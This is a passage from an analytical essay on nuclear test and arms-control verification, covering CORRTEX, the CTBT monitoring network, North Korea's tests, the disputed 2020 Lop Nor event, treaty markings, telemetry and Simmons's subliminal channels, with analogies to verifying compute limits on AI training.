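President Reagan wanted to renegotiate verification around an on-site method called CORRTEX, short for Continuous Reflectometry for Radius versus Time Experiments. A crew lowers an electrical cable into a hole drilled about ten metres from the one that holds the nuclear device. When the device explodes, the spreading shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up. Instruments on the surface measure how fast the cable shortens, which gives the radius of the shock wave from one millisecond to the next. Analysts then estimate the yield by fitting a formula derived from past American tests to these measurements.

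CORRTEX measures a natural signature, but it requires the tester's consent and has its own calibration problems. A one-metre error in the distance between cable and device can change the estimate for a 150-kiloton test by about 50 kilotons. The estimate also depends on which data analysts use. For Piledriver, an American test of 62 kilotons in granite, the readings from one 4.5-millisecond stretch gave an average of 110 kilotons. A narrower stretch gave 60, but analysts knew to choose it only from experience with similar tests in similar rock. The Reagan administration claimed accuracy within a factor of 1.3 based on four trials in Nevada, but only for tests above 50 kilotons in kinds of rock that American testers knew.

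In 1987 specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories met in Geneva to help the diplomats resolve the dispute. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, the two sides decided to let their experts compare measurement methods on real explosions. They agreed to design the experiment at the Washington summit of December 1987, according to a White House statement in the Reagan Library (1988). The United States exploded one device in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and the Soviet Union exploded another at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Each government let the other's scientists measure the yield at its test site with their own shock-wave equipment.

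The *Washington Post* reported that CORRTEX had measured the Nevada test at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit, though the State Department said that the test complied. The Soviet news agency TASS announced that distant Soviet seismometers had measured 140 kilotons, which it said was the planned yield. The highest CORRTEX figure is only 1.16 times the Soviet one, so the methods agreed to within the accuracy claimed for CORRTEX. One explosion could not show which method was more accurate, and TASS was not a neutral source. But the two tests did show that seismologists' long-range estimate of the bias was essentially correct.

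After the second test, the White House said in a statement, also in the Reagan Library, that the experiments had demonstrated the "effectiveness and nonintrusiveness" of CORRTEX. It wanted the Soviet Union to accept routine use of the method and had been insisting on using it to measure every Soviet test above 50 kilotons. The 1990 protocol provided for shock-wave measurements, seismic monitoring and on-site inspections. For tests of 50 kilotons or more, the verifier could also record the explosion at designated seismic stations inside the testing country. The US Senate consented to ratification on 25 September 1990, and the Arms Control Association gives 11 December as the date of entry into force, seven weeks after the last Soviet nuclear test.

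### Were remote methods already good enough?

Many seismologists thought the United States had spent years negotiating for something it didn't need. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1988 that CORRTEX would not be significantly more accurate than well-calibrated seismic methods. Analysts could also reduce random error by combining yield estimates from P waves, surface waves and Lg waves, which travel through the Earth's crust. If each of Z independent methods is accurate to within a factor K, the combination is accurate to within K^(1/√Z). Combining two methods that are each accurate to within a factor of 2 gives a factor of 1.6, and combining three gives 1.5. Calibrating the Soviet site could bring the factor close to the 1.3 that seismologists already achieved in Nevada.

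A Soviet journal later published the yields of past tests. A seismic station in Norway had recorded Lg waves from four of the more recent ones, and the yields estimated from those waves were all within a factor of 1.3 of the published figures. This is limited evidence, because it covers only four tests and the published yields came from the Soviet authorities themselves. The US government had yields for six more Soviet explosions but refused to release them.

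CORRTEX also could not help to verify a complete ban, because it required a hole beside the explosion, and a country testing in secret would not let inspectors drill one. Frank Gaffney, who had recently left a senior post in the Pentagon, wrote in 1988 that officials who opposed a test ban saw such limitations as virtues. The longer negotiators spent on CORRTEX, the longer they could put off a ban. Van der Vink and Paine conclude that this delaying strategy worked. Both had a stake in the issue. Van der Vink worked for a consortium that was installing seismic stations in the former Soviet Union, and Paine for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group that had put seismometers around the Soviet test site in 1986. But Gaffney had no reason to favor their side, and his account supports their claim about the officials' motive.

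The seismologists' case still depended on good calibration, which required true yields for Soviet tests. A suspicious government might not believe the yields it was given, but with CORRTEX it could measure a yield itself on site. CORRTEX was therefore useful for calibrating seismic methods, even if it was not worth using at every test.

### Calibrating a limit in FLOP

A rule that applies to training runs above a set number of FLOP needs a similar conversion. A verifier cannot observe the operations from outside and would have to estimate them, for instance by multiplying the electricity used by the number of operations the chips perform per unit of energy. If the agreed constant is wrong by a factor of two, a run of 6 × 10^25 FLOP may be estimated at 1.2 × 10^26, and its operator would be accused of crossing a threshold of 10^26. The parties would do well to agree on the conversion, the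 margin of error and the treatment of small overshoots before anyone is accused.

Verifiers of AI computation could calibrate their instruments as the nuclear states did in 1988. An operator would run a computation of known size at a declared site while the verifier's instruments recorded it. The calibration would not last as long as one for Semipalatinsk, where the rock stays the same for millions of years, because data centres regularly replace their chips and software. The operator also has some control over how instrument readings convert to computation size. If it calibrated with wasteful software and then trained with efficient software, later runs would look smaller than they were.

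Better estimates may also require more disclosure. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* lists what a monitor might want to know to judge whether a run stayed below the threshold: the number of chips, how they are connected, how busy they are, what passes over the network, and the training workload. A rival with this information could learn how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power and which facilities do national-security work.

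Even an accurate FLOP count would be only a proxy for what governments care about. The 150-kiloton limit lost some of its military importance as missiles became more accurate and designers learned to extrapolate from smaller tests. More efficient algorithms could weaken a FLOP limit in the same way, and Baker suggests that states would ideally update the threshold as such algorithms appear.

The joint experiment began with weapons scientists talking to each other. Panda and McKeon want AI verification to draw on that kind of experience, and in 2026 they proposed an "expert verification exchange". They urge researchers to prepare the technical work now, even if a political opening seems unlikely, and want the AI and nuclear communities to talk more. They also warn that good technical work may fail when somebody has to turn it into a diplomatic agreement and lasting institutions. The dispute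 over the 150-kiloton limit supports this warning. American officials had known about the bias between test sites since the 1960s, but in the 1980s their government was still accusing the Soviet Union on the basis of estimates that only half corrected for it.

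## The global monitoring network: North Korea's tests and the disputed 2020 event at Lop Nor

In September 1996, less than six years after the 150-kiloton treaty came into force, states began signing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans every nuclear explosion. Verifying the ban doesn't require measuring yields, because explosions of any yield are illegal, but the older difficulty of telling a small explosion from an earthquake returns. Liang (2026) explains in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* that the negotiators understood the ban to cover any explosion with a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction. Some of these explosions will always be too small for any sensor network to detect reliably from a distance.

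### Four kinds of sensor

A preparatory commission in Vienna runs the International Monitoring System. The commission is usually called CTBTO, the initials of the future treaty organisation. The finished network will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). By the end of 2025 the commission had certified 293 stations and 14 laboratories.

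| Stations | What they record | Planned | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | Waves through the ground | 50 | 45 |
| Auxiliary seismic | The same, to refine location and size | 120 | 110 |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound in the oceans | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound | Very low-pitched sound in the air | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles and, at some stations, gases | 80 | 73 |

Eleven hydroacoustic stations can monitor the world's oceans because sound travels thousands of kilometres under water with little loss. Seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound stations detect the energy an explosion releases, and analysts use the data to work out where and when it happened. Only the radionuclide stations can show that the explosion was nuclear.

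The stations send their recordings to the International Data Centre in Vienna. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) describes how the centre turns seismic recordings into a list of events. For each station, a computer divides the signal's average strength over a short recent period by its average over a longer period, and reports a detection when the ratio passes a set level. A second program then searches for sources, each with a single place, time and magnitude, that would explain the detections at different stations. Human analysts check the resulting list and publish a reviewed bulletin. About 60 per cent of the events in the bulletin start from the automatic list, and analysts find the others by different procedures, including searches from scratch.

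Some stations are arrays of many seismometers, as the Panel on Seismic Improvement proposed in 1959. In theory, averaging their recordings improves sensitivity by the square root of the number of instruments, so an array of 16 could detect signals four times weaker than a single seismometer can, but the gain is smaller in practice.

Robert Floyd, the CTBTO's executive secretary, puts the network's detection threshold at about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima yield (Floyd (2026), in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*). A tamped explosion of that size would have a magnitude of about 4.2, according to the relation between magnitude and yield at Semipalatinsk. This fits Kitov's estimate that the reviewed bulletin seems to be complete down to about magnitude 4 in the region around Lop Nor, the Chinese test site. Below that, the bulletin misses a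 growing share of real events. The 500-tonne threshold applies everywhere, so the network can detect smaller explosions in some regions.

### How xenon confirms a nuclear explosion

Analysts cannot distinguish a nuclear explosion from a chemical one of the same size in the same hole using seismic data alone. But nuclear explosions split heavy atoms, and some of the fragments are radioactive forms of the gas xenon, which chemical explosives do not produce. Xenon hardly reacts with anything, so it may seep out through cracks in rock that traps most other fission products, sometimes weeks later. Wind then carries it to the monitoring stations.

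Nuclear reactors and factories that make medical isotopes also release xenon, so detecting it doesn't prove there was a test. Analysts look at the ratios between its isotopes, which decay at different rates. A reactor makes xenon for months, and the longer-lived isotopes build up in the fuel while the shorter-lived ones decay almost as fast as they form. An explosion makes its fission products in an instant. The ratios therefore start at different values and change predictably, which also lets analysts estimate when the fission took place. They then run weather models backwards to find where the gas could have come from.

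Xenon-133, the isotope that stations most often find, has a half-life of about 5.2 days, so less than a thousandth of it remains after 55 days. A tester who seals the tunnel well enough to hold the gas for a few months removes the best proof that the explosion was nuclear. The network's coverage is also thinner for xenon than for seismic waves. Only 40 of the 80 radionuclide stations are meant to have xenon equipment, and by the end of 2025 the CTBTO had installed 32 of these systems and certified 26.

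### North Korea's six tests

North Korea carried out all six of its declared tests at the Punggye-ri site. The third column of the table below gives yields calculated from the measured magnitudes using the Semipalatinsk relation. The fourth gives the rough range of commonly published estimates.

| Date | Magnitude | Yield by the Semipalatinsk relation (kt) | Published estimates (kt) | Xenon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
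| 9 October 2006 | 4.1 | 0.3 | Under 1 | Found in Canada about two weeks later |
| 25 May 2009 | 4.5 | 1.2 | 2–5 | None found |
| 12 February 2013 | 4.9 | 4 | 6–14 | Found in Japan 55 days later |
| 6 January 2016 | 4.8 | 3 | 6–10 | Found in Japan about seven weeks later, link uncertain |
| 9 September 2016 | 5.1 | 7 | 10–25 | No confirmed link |
| 3 September 2017 | 6.1 | 160 | 100–250 | South Korea reported traces within days |

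The two yield columns differ by a factor of two or more for several tests. North Korea has never disclosed a yield that would let outsiders calibrate the site. It also seems to have buried some devices deeper than their size required, and extra depth weakens the waves. The uncertainty affects estimates of how powerful North Korea's warheads are, but it would not affect a ruling under a complete ban.

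The network was far from finished at the time of the 2006 test, but more than 20 of its seismic stations recorded the explosion. A station at Yellowknife in northern Canada also picked up xenon-133, which weather models traced back to North Korea. By then, American aircraft had collected radioactive debris closer to the site. After the 2013 test, xenon took almost eight weeks to appear, but the station at Takasaki in Japan found two xenon isotopes in a ratio that matched fission on about the day of the test. The xenon found in 2016 was weaker evidence, as it was merely compatible with a delayed leak from the January test. After the 2017 test, South Korean officials attributed the xenon-133 they found to North Korea, but they could not tell from it whether the device was a hydrogen bomb, as North Korea claimed.

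So the most specific natural signature was clearly present after two or three of the six tests. Nobody seriously doubts that the others were nuclear, because North Korea announced them, they took place in the same mountain area, and imitating the 2009 explosion with chemical explosives would have meant stacking thousands of tonnes in a tunnel. The last argument depends on size and doesn't apply to an explosion equivalent to a few tonnes of TNT.

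A fainter event at the same site remains in dispute. In spring 2010, stations in the region recorded fission products that matched no declared test. *Reexamination confirming additional seismic evidence for the 12 May 2010 low-yield nuclear test* uses Chinese seismic records to place a small event on that date within 2 kilometres of the 2009 test site. Other seismologists have judged the event to be an earthquake. Neither the seismic nor the radioactive evidence was convincing on its own.

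### A ban that is not in force

The treaty takes effect 180 days after ratification by all 44 listed states, which had nuclear weapons or the potential to make them. *Что такое ДВЗЯИ* ("What is the CTBT"), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports 188 signatories and 179 ratifications, but only 35 ratifications from the 44 listed states. The United States, China, Egypt, Israel and Iran have signed without ratifying, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 to match the American position.

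The monitoring stations already operate, although the treaty is not in force. Floyd says in an interview by Черненко, *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*, that Russia hosts 32 of the network's facilities and still sends their data to Vienna. Monitoring is one of the treaty's four means of verification, along with confidence-building measures, formal consultations about suspicious events, and on-site inspections. Floyd (2026), in *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd*, told diplomats in Geneva that the negotiators had intended the other three for disputed claims and for explosions below 500 tonnes. Those three do not formally apply until the treaty enters into force.

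Inspectors on site could look for evidence that distant stations cannot record. Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026) lists sensors that measure small changes in gravity or in the ground's electrical resistance, which can reveal a hidden cavity. Seismometers laid out over the site could also be used to map new voids underground by recording artificial vibrations. In 2026 the CTBTO rehearsed an inspection in Namibia, its first full exercise since 2014. About 250 experts from more than 60 countries took part, according to Черненко. The organisers planted physical evidence, and participants played either the inspectors or the inspected state.

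Even with the treaty in force, an inspection would need the votes of at least 30 of the 51 members of the organisation's executive council. No single state would have the veto that the Soviet Union had wanted in 1958, but an accuser would need evidence good enough to persuade those 30 members. The treaty also limits the search area to 1,000 square kilometres and 50 kilometres across, so inspectors would need a fairly accurate location beforehand.

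### 22 June 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020. He said China had hidden the test by decoupling it in an underground cavity. Liang calls this the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory. In 2019 the State Department had expressed only "concerns" about activity at Lop Nor. DiNanno also alleged that China was preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tons.

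Floyd answered the same day that the network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test at that time, and that later analysis had not changed this. On 17 February another State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, said that station PS23, at Makanchi in Kazakhstan, had recorded a magnitude 2.75 explosion at Lop Nor, about 720 kilometres away. Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*, a Reuters report, quotes him as saying the signal was "entirely not consistent with an earthquake" and did not fit mining blasts either. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the charge "entirely unfounded" and said the United States wanted an excuse to resume its own tests.

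Floyd then issued a second statement, saying that the network had detected "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart" at 09:18 UTC (Floyd (2026)). They were far below the 500-tonne level, and "with this data alone" nobody could assess their cause with confidence. The two statements are compatible, because a signal too weak to classify does not count as an event consistent with a nuclear test. The first statement therefore did not clear China, though a reader could easily have thought it did.

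The station detected the signal, but its cause is disputed, and the evidence about the cause is thin. NORSAR, a Norwegian institute that monitors for nuclear tests, found the 09:18 signal independently. The signal's compressional (P) waves were strong compared with its shear waves, as in an explosion. In NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026), the institute's head of seismology, Ben Dando, agrees that the ratios fit an explosion but says the signal was weak and came from a single station. A single station cannot show whether the P waves varied with direction, as an earthquake's do. NORSAR concluded that it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

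Yeaw spoke of "a singular explosion", so the pair of signals also needs explaining. According to Science, an explosion can be followed by a second jolt when its cavity collapses, though earthquakes also come in pairs. In North Korea, seismologists recorded what was probably a collapse about eight and a half minutes after the 2017 test. However, a cavity collapses where the explosion was, and the two positions that Floyd gives for the Lop Nor events are about 59 kilometres apart. That distance would rule out a collapse if the positions were accurate, but they probably aren't, because NORSAR could not locate its signal precisely and an error of tens of kilometres is quite possible with so little data. The distance is also more than the treaty would allow a single inspection to span.

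By a rough calculation, the signal's magnitude fits either a few tonnes of ordinary explosive or a hidden nuclear test of some hundreds of tonnes. If the Semipalatinsk relation holds at Lop Nor, and for explosions far smaller than the ones it came from, magnitude 2.75 corresponds to about 5.4 tonnes of tamped explosive. The nuclear analyst Christopher Wright told Science that a chemical explosion of "only a few to several tons" could have caused the signal. If the event was a decoupled nuclear test, as the United States alleges, its true yield would have been larger. Liang cites a 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, which found that a cavity in rock would reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40, compared with a recorded maximum of 70 in salt. China's known tests at Lop Nor were in granite and other rock. Applying the factors for rock to 5.4 tonnes gives a true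 yield of roughly 110 to 220 tonnes. If the factors apply to the size of the waves instead of the yield, the same relation gives about 290 to 740 tonnes.

### Independent searches

Kitov reanalyzed the network's data using waveform cross-correlation, a more sensitive method that takes the recording of a known event as a template and searches for later signals of nearly the same shape. Events close together send waves along almost the same path, so their recordings look alike, and the method can find signals about ten times weaker than standard processing can. Kitov used 76 templates from the region to search the three days from 21 to 23 June 2020 and found 30 small events, 12 of them on 22 June. The reviewed bulletin had listed only one event for the region over those days, of magnitude 3.87.

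Twenty of the 30 fell between 06:00 and 15:00, which suggested to Kitov that most came from open-pit mining and other industry. The results are automatic and no analyst has confirmed them, and Kitov does not single out the pair at 09:18. They do provide a background rate for the region of about ten tiny events a day, mostly during working hours, so two more at 09:18 are not suspicious in themselves. The American case therefore depends on the shape of one weak signal and on its apparent origin near a test site.

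In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, CSIS, a Washington research institute, examined satellite images of one tunnel and found nothing that supported or disproved the claim. It also searched seismic databases and found no event at the site that day, but this means little because global catalogues usually omit events this small in remote areas. The databases did include a magnitude 4.1 event about 200 kilometres away, at 6:38 p.m. local time. This is almost certainly the 10:38 UTC event in the reviewed bulletin, and it has no apparent connection with the test site.

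A stronger signal makes it much easier to tell an earthquake from an explosion. On 27 February 2022, a magnitude 4.8 event occurred close to the Lop Nor test site. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) compared its waves with older recordings and found that they resembled earlier earthquakes in the region more than China's past nuclear tests. Stations in central Asia and as far away as Alaska had recorded good signals. The 2020 event was two magnitudes lower, so its waves were about a hundred times smaller.

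Liang notes that a 2020 report by Anna Péczeli and Bruce Goodwin, of a research centre at a US weapons laboratory, suggested that templates from earlier explosions at known test sites might let the network detect new explosions there of a few tonnes or less. But a template works only near the original explosion, and a decoupled test in a new part of a large site might not resemble it.

### An experiment in Nevada

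On 30 September 2026 the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after American warheads, set off chemical explosives containing radioactive tracers in P Tunnel at the Nevada test site. The experiment was meant to improve the detection of decoupled explosions, the kind of test that Washington accuses China of conducting, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026). The Energy Department said it would use the data to check its scientific models and refine its detection algorithms.

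The experiment belongs to a series that began well before the accusation. In October 2023, a team led by the NNSA set off 16.3 tonnes of explosive in the same tunnel, also to improve the detection of low-yield tests (NNSA (2023)). Los Alamos National Laboratory, a weapons laboratory that took part, said that two more explosions would follow in 2026 and 2027. The series is meant to compare a tamped explosion with a partly decoupled one and a fully decoupled one. Because all three are in the same tunnel, differences between their signals should mostly come from the cavity. Latter's 1959 estimate lacked this control because it compared explosions in two different rocks. The tracers are just as important, because they show how quickly gas escapes through the rock, and xenon would be the best proof of a hidden test.

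Decoupling may make the gas harder to contain. Kitov points out that in hard rock the gas may seep through cracks to the surface and expose a test that no seismometer recorded. Thick salt would hold it better, and Kitov suggests searching areas with such deposits first. Nobody has publicly reported xenon from the 2020 event, so if it was a test in granite, either China sealed the cavity well or the wind happened to carry the gas away from detectors.

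Experiments like these can lower the detection threshold for future tests, but they probably can't settle what happened in 2020. Even a better model of decoupled explosions would have to be applied to a weak recording from a single station. The Nevada tunnel is also in tuff, while the rock at Lop Nor is granite, and chemical explosives release their energy more slowly than a nuclear device and produce far more gas.

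### Below 500 tonnes

How much the gap matters depends on what a state could learn from a very small test. The National Academies thought explosions under 100 tons could help with safety tests and simple low-yield weapons, and those between 100 tons and a kiloton could help improve some implosion designs, in which explosives squeeze the nuclear material. The report also noted that a tester could not be sure how well a cavity would muffle the blast, and would risk a stronger signal than planned. China has more to gain from such tests than its rivals because it has carried out only 45 known tests, while the United States has carried out more than a thousand.

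Governments drafting a limit on AI training can set the threshold well above the smallest run that monitors reliably notice, just as the 150-kiloton limit was far above the smallest explosion that seismologists could detect. The negotiators of a complete test ban did not have this option. A ban on all training of a given kind would have the same weakness as the test ban, because violations too small to detect would be possible.

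In that range, a government that wants to prove its case needs other evidence. *Science* mentions photographs of a containment vessel before its installation, intercepted conversations between weapons scientists, and air samples from the American aircraft that collect radioactive debris. US officials have not said whether they have such evidence for 2020, and outsiders cannot tell whether they are protecting their sources or have nothing to show. The accusation came a few months after President Trump announced that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, which gave Washington a reason to want a Chinese test. That motive makes the claim harder to accept on trust, though it could still be true.

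China could do the most to resolve the dispute, because the China Earthquake Administration has a large network of seismometers that is mostly closed to foreigners. The geophysicist Paul Richards told Science that Chinese seismologists "surely have such data sets" and that other countries should encourage China to share them. Recordings from several directions might show whether the ground moved as it does in an earthquake. A government that suspects China of testing would still have to decide whether to trust the recordings, since China made them with its own instruments and has kept them for six years.

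## Signatures created by agreement in nuclear arms control

China's recordings of the 2020 event would be more convincing if Washington and Beijing had agreed beforehand on the instruments and on a way to show that nobody had altered the data. Negotiators have made such agreements for other nuclear limits. Governments often created the signature themselves because what they wanted to limit gave off no useful signal. For example, a bomber that carries cruise missiles looks much like one that doesn't when seen from above, and a locked store of plutonium looks the same when some of it is missing.

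### Marking bombers for satellites

President Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, in June 1979. The text, reprinted in the National Academies' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet*, set a combined limit of 1,320 for each side on heavy bombers equipped for cruise missiles with a range above 600 kilometres and launchers for missiles with several independently aimed warheads. At most 1,200 of the 1,320 could be missile launchers. A side with 1,200 launchers could therefore equip 120 bombers, and would have to give up one launcher for each additional bomber.

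Nobody can reliably tell a cruise missile's range or type of warhead from the outside, so the treaty counted aircraft. If a type of bomber carried cruise missiles, every bomber of that type counted unless the owner made the exempt ones visibly different. Because ambiguous bombers counted, the owner had a reason to make the difference easy to see. The negotiators similarly counted every missile launcher around Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, in Soviet Ukraine, as a multiple-warhead launcher, because satellite images could not show which of them held single-warhead missiles.

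The treaty's strictest test required a *functionally related observable difference*, a visible feature, such as the presence or absence of a bomb bay, that indicates whether an aircraft can perform a given mission. The other side had to be able to check the feature by national technical means. The Soviet Union promised to give the 31 Myasishchev bombers it used as tankers such differences within six months of the treaty's entry into force.

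For existing bombers, the negotiators required only that a B-52 or Tu-95 with cruise missiles look different from one without them. The difference did not have to relate to the missiles. This suited the US Air Force, which was putting cruise missiles on only some of its B-52Gs. AirVectors, an enthusiast's website on military aircraft, reports that 98 received them from 1982. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, noted that year that 67 would not. Engineers added small fairings to the 98 where the front of each wing meets the fuselage, so that satellites could recognise them. The later B-52H already had distinctive engines, and every one was to carry cruise missiles, but the Air Force still gave it a pair of large antennas solely to identify it.

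The fairing was in effect a declaration attached to the aircraft. Nobody would gain by faking one, because a bomber with a fairing counted against the limit. A cheat would have put missiles on a bomber without a fairing, and satellites would have had to detect some other sign, such as the missiles themselves, which a B-52G carried on pylons under its wings. A functional difference gives better protection because the owner has to rebuild the aircraft to restore the missing capability.

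The US Senate never ratified SALT II, but the United States kept to its limits for seven years. In November 1986 it openly broke them by deploying its 131st bomber armed with cruise missiles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Breaks SALT II Limit, Deploys 131st Nuclear B-52*. The markings let the Soviet Union count American bombers but could not stop the United States from deploying more.

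START I, the 1991 US-Soviet treaty that reduced long-range weapons, kept the idea and added inspectors who could measure the differences up close. The US Department of Defense records that the agreed features for the American B-1 included the absence of a large blade antenna on top of the fuselage and a set number of attachment joints for external pylons. According to a letter on the Federation of American Scientists website, the Soviet Union proposed to supply photographs of the Tu-95RTs, a naval reconnaissance version of its Tu-95 bomber, and to exhibit one.

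Owners can also reverse such changes. Under New START, the United States removed the nuclear capability of 30 B-52Hs. *After New START* (Scappatura and Tanter, 2026), written days before the treaty was due to expire, reports that Congress had ordered the Air Force to convert them back. Without adding any aircraft, this would raise the nuclear-capable fleet from 46 to 76 and the number of cruise missiles it could carry from 920 to 1,520.

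### Listening to missile tests

A missile on a test flight radios measurements such as acceleration, fuel pressure and temperature to the ground. This data is called telemetry. Engineers need it because the missile is usually destroyed in the test. A rival's ships, aircraft and ground stations can record the same broadcast.

Telemetry lets analysts estimate weights that no satellite can photograph. A rocket stage's acceleration equals its thrust divided by its mass. Suppose the last stage pushes with constant thrust and its measured acceleration jumps from 10 to 11 metres per second squared at the moment it releases a warhead. Its mass must have fallen to 10/11 of what it was, so the warhead made up about 9 per cent of the total. (The small amount of fuel burned in that moment hardly changes the answer.)

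SALT II depended on such estimates. It allowed each side one new type of land-based intercontinental missile. A missile counted as new if its length, diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight differed by more than 5 per cent from that of an existing one. Throw-weight is the combined weight of the warheads, the device that releases them and the decoys. The treaty also limited how many times a missile could release a warhead, or simulate releasing one, during a test. Without this limit, a side could have practised releasing ten warheads from a missile it declared as carrying six.

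Encrypting the telemetry would have hidden much of this. SALT II allowed encryption except "whenever such denial impedes verification", but the two sides could disagree about which measurements the verifier needed. The United States could not easily tell Moscow which measurements it was missing without revealing what its listening posts could intercept. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of encrypting too much, and the two sides never settled the dispute under that treaty.

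START I removed most of the room for argument about telemetry. The tester had to broadcast its telemetry and then hand over tapes of everything it had broadcast. It had a limited right to "encapsulate" data, or store them on board in a capsule for later recovery, according to an official American analysis on the Federation of American Scientists website. Neither side could encrypt telemetry outside the agreed exceptions.

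The parties also agreed on how to make the tapes playable and interpretable. Under the US State Department's *Annex 1 to the Telemetry Protocol*, each country supplied the other with playback equipment. The *Telemetry Protocol* itself required the tester to identify any gaps or poor stretches in the recording and to explain them where possible. *Annex 2 to the Telemetry Protocol* also required the tester to provide a profile of the missile's acceleration. The recipient could not publish the data, which limited the disclosure to one rival.

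Telemetry is partly a natural signature and partly an engineered one. A missile can fly without it, so engineers have to add it, but they add it for their own use. A tester who suppressed it completely would learn little from the flight. A tester who falsified it would need a second, secret channel to get the true measurements, and the verifier could compare the tapes with its own recordings of the broadcast. The fairing on a B-52G lacked this protection against tampering because the US Air Force had no use for it apart from the treaty.

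New START relaxed the telemetry rules. The Daily Signal, a conservative American news site, complained that the two sides had agreed to only one exchange of telemetry a year, and that Russia could choose flights of ageing missiles and encrypt the rest. The complaint has some merit if the goal is to follow Russian missile development, but New START did not limit throw-weight, so checking compliance depended much less on telemetry. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* adds that after the Cold War each country may have been more confident that the other intended to comply.

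### A trustworthy sensor on foreign soil

Anyone within range can pick up a missile's radio signals, but a seismic station inside the host country sends its data out through territory the host controls. Sealed automatic stations had already been part of the 1963 dispute. The mathematician Gustavus Simmons later worked on the problem at Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory.

The verifier fears that the host will replace the recording of a test with one from a quiet day, while the host fears that the station will send out more than ground motion, such as the results of eavesdropping. The host can alter unencrypted readings, but if the station encrypts everything, the host cannot see what leaves its territory.

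The solution is "authentication without secrecy", which Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, traces to plans for monitoring a complete test ban. The station adds an agreed pattern to each reading and encrypts the two together. In Simmons's example, the reading is 48 bits long and the pattern is 16 zeros. Only 2^48 of the 2^64 possible encrypted messages decrypt to something that ends in 16 zeros, so a forger who does not know the encryption key and picks a message at random has a one in 65,536 chance of having it accepted. A longer pattern lowers the chance.

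The host also needs to read the messages. In an ordinary cipher the same key encrypts and decrypts, so a host that had the key could forge messages. The verifier can therefore release each key only after the station has sent the message, and the host learns what left its territory too late to stop it. A cipher with separate keys for encrypting and decrypting avoids this problem. The encrypting key stays secret inside the station and the host holds the decrypting key from the start, so the host can read every message before passing it on but cannot forge one.

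Signing protects the data only after the sensor has recorded them. The station needs a tamper-resistant housing, because a host that extracted the secret key could sign anything. A host could also leave the station untouched and run heavy machinery beside it, and the signature on the noisy recording would still be valid. The verifier would have to notice the noise and treat it as suspicious.

Stations of the International Monitoring System now routinely sign their data digitally, so the data centre in Vienna can check that nobody has changed the data in transit.

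### The hidden channel

In 1978 the United States was considering a system that would show the Soviet Union how many Minuteman missiles stood in a field of 1,000 silos without showing which silos held them. Hiding the locations would protect the missiles, because an attacker would have to hit all 1,000 silos. Simmons (1998) recalls in *The history of subliminal channels* that the system's messages would have needed signatures that the Soviet side could verify and the Americans could not forge. He discovered that these signatures could carry information hidden from the Americans. Ten bits would be enough to identify one silo, since 2^10 is 1,024.

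In the simplest version, which uses the cipher with two keys, the station's designer secretly gives it two encrypting keys, A and B. The host's single decrypting key recovers the same reading whichever one the station used. The station uses key A to send a 0 and key B to send a 1. The host decrypts the message, sees an ordinary reading and lets it through. The designer then encrypts that reading with both keys and checks which result matches the message. Simmons called this a subliminal channel.

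In that version, each hidden bit removes one bit of protection against forgery. With 48-bit readings and 16 zeros, a second key doubles the number of acceptable messages to 2^49, so a forger's chance rises to one in 32,768. Many digital signatures already contain a random number, so they allow a much larger hidden channel without this loss of protection.

One example is the signature scheme published by the cryptographer Taher ElGamal. The signer keeps a number *u* secret and publishes a prime *p*, a number *w*, and *w^u* mod *p*, where "mod *p*" means the remainder after division by *p*. To sign a message *m*, the signer picks a random number *r*, calculates

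x = w^r mod p

and then finds a *y* such that

m = ux + ry mod (p − 1)

The signature is the pair (*x*, *y*). Anyone can check it with the published numbers. But a signer can use a secret message as *r* instead of a random number, and somebody who knows *u* can recover it:

r = (m − ux) / y mod (p − 1)

As an example with small numbers, let *p* = 23, *w* = 5 and *u* = 7, and let the open message be 15 and the hidden one 5. Then *x* = 5^5 mod 23 = 20, and *y* = 19. The host sees a valid signature (20, 19) on the message 15. The secret recipient calculates 15 − 7 × 20, which is 7 mod 22, and divides by 19. Dividing by 19 mod 22 is the same as multiplying by 7, so the result is 49, or 5 mod 22, which is the hidden message. Real signatures use very large numbers, and the hidden message can then be as long as the open one.

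In his 1985 paper, Simmons treated another signature scheme as the most practical carrier for a hidden channel. J. M. Pollard broke that scheme within a week of the conference where Simmons presented the work. But Simmons later found a similar channel in the US government's digital signature standard, according to an abstract reposted by a member of the Cypherpunks mailing list (1993). The same risk would apply to signed attestations from AI chips if the device can choose a random number that the host cannot check.

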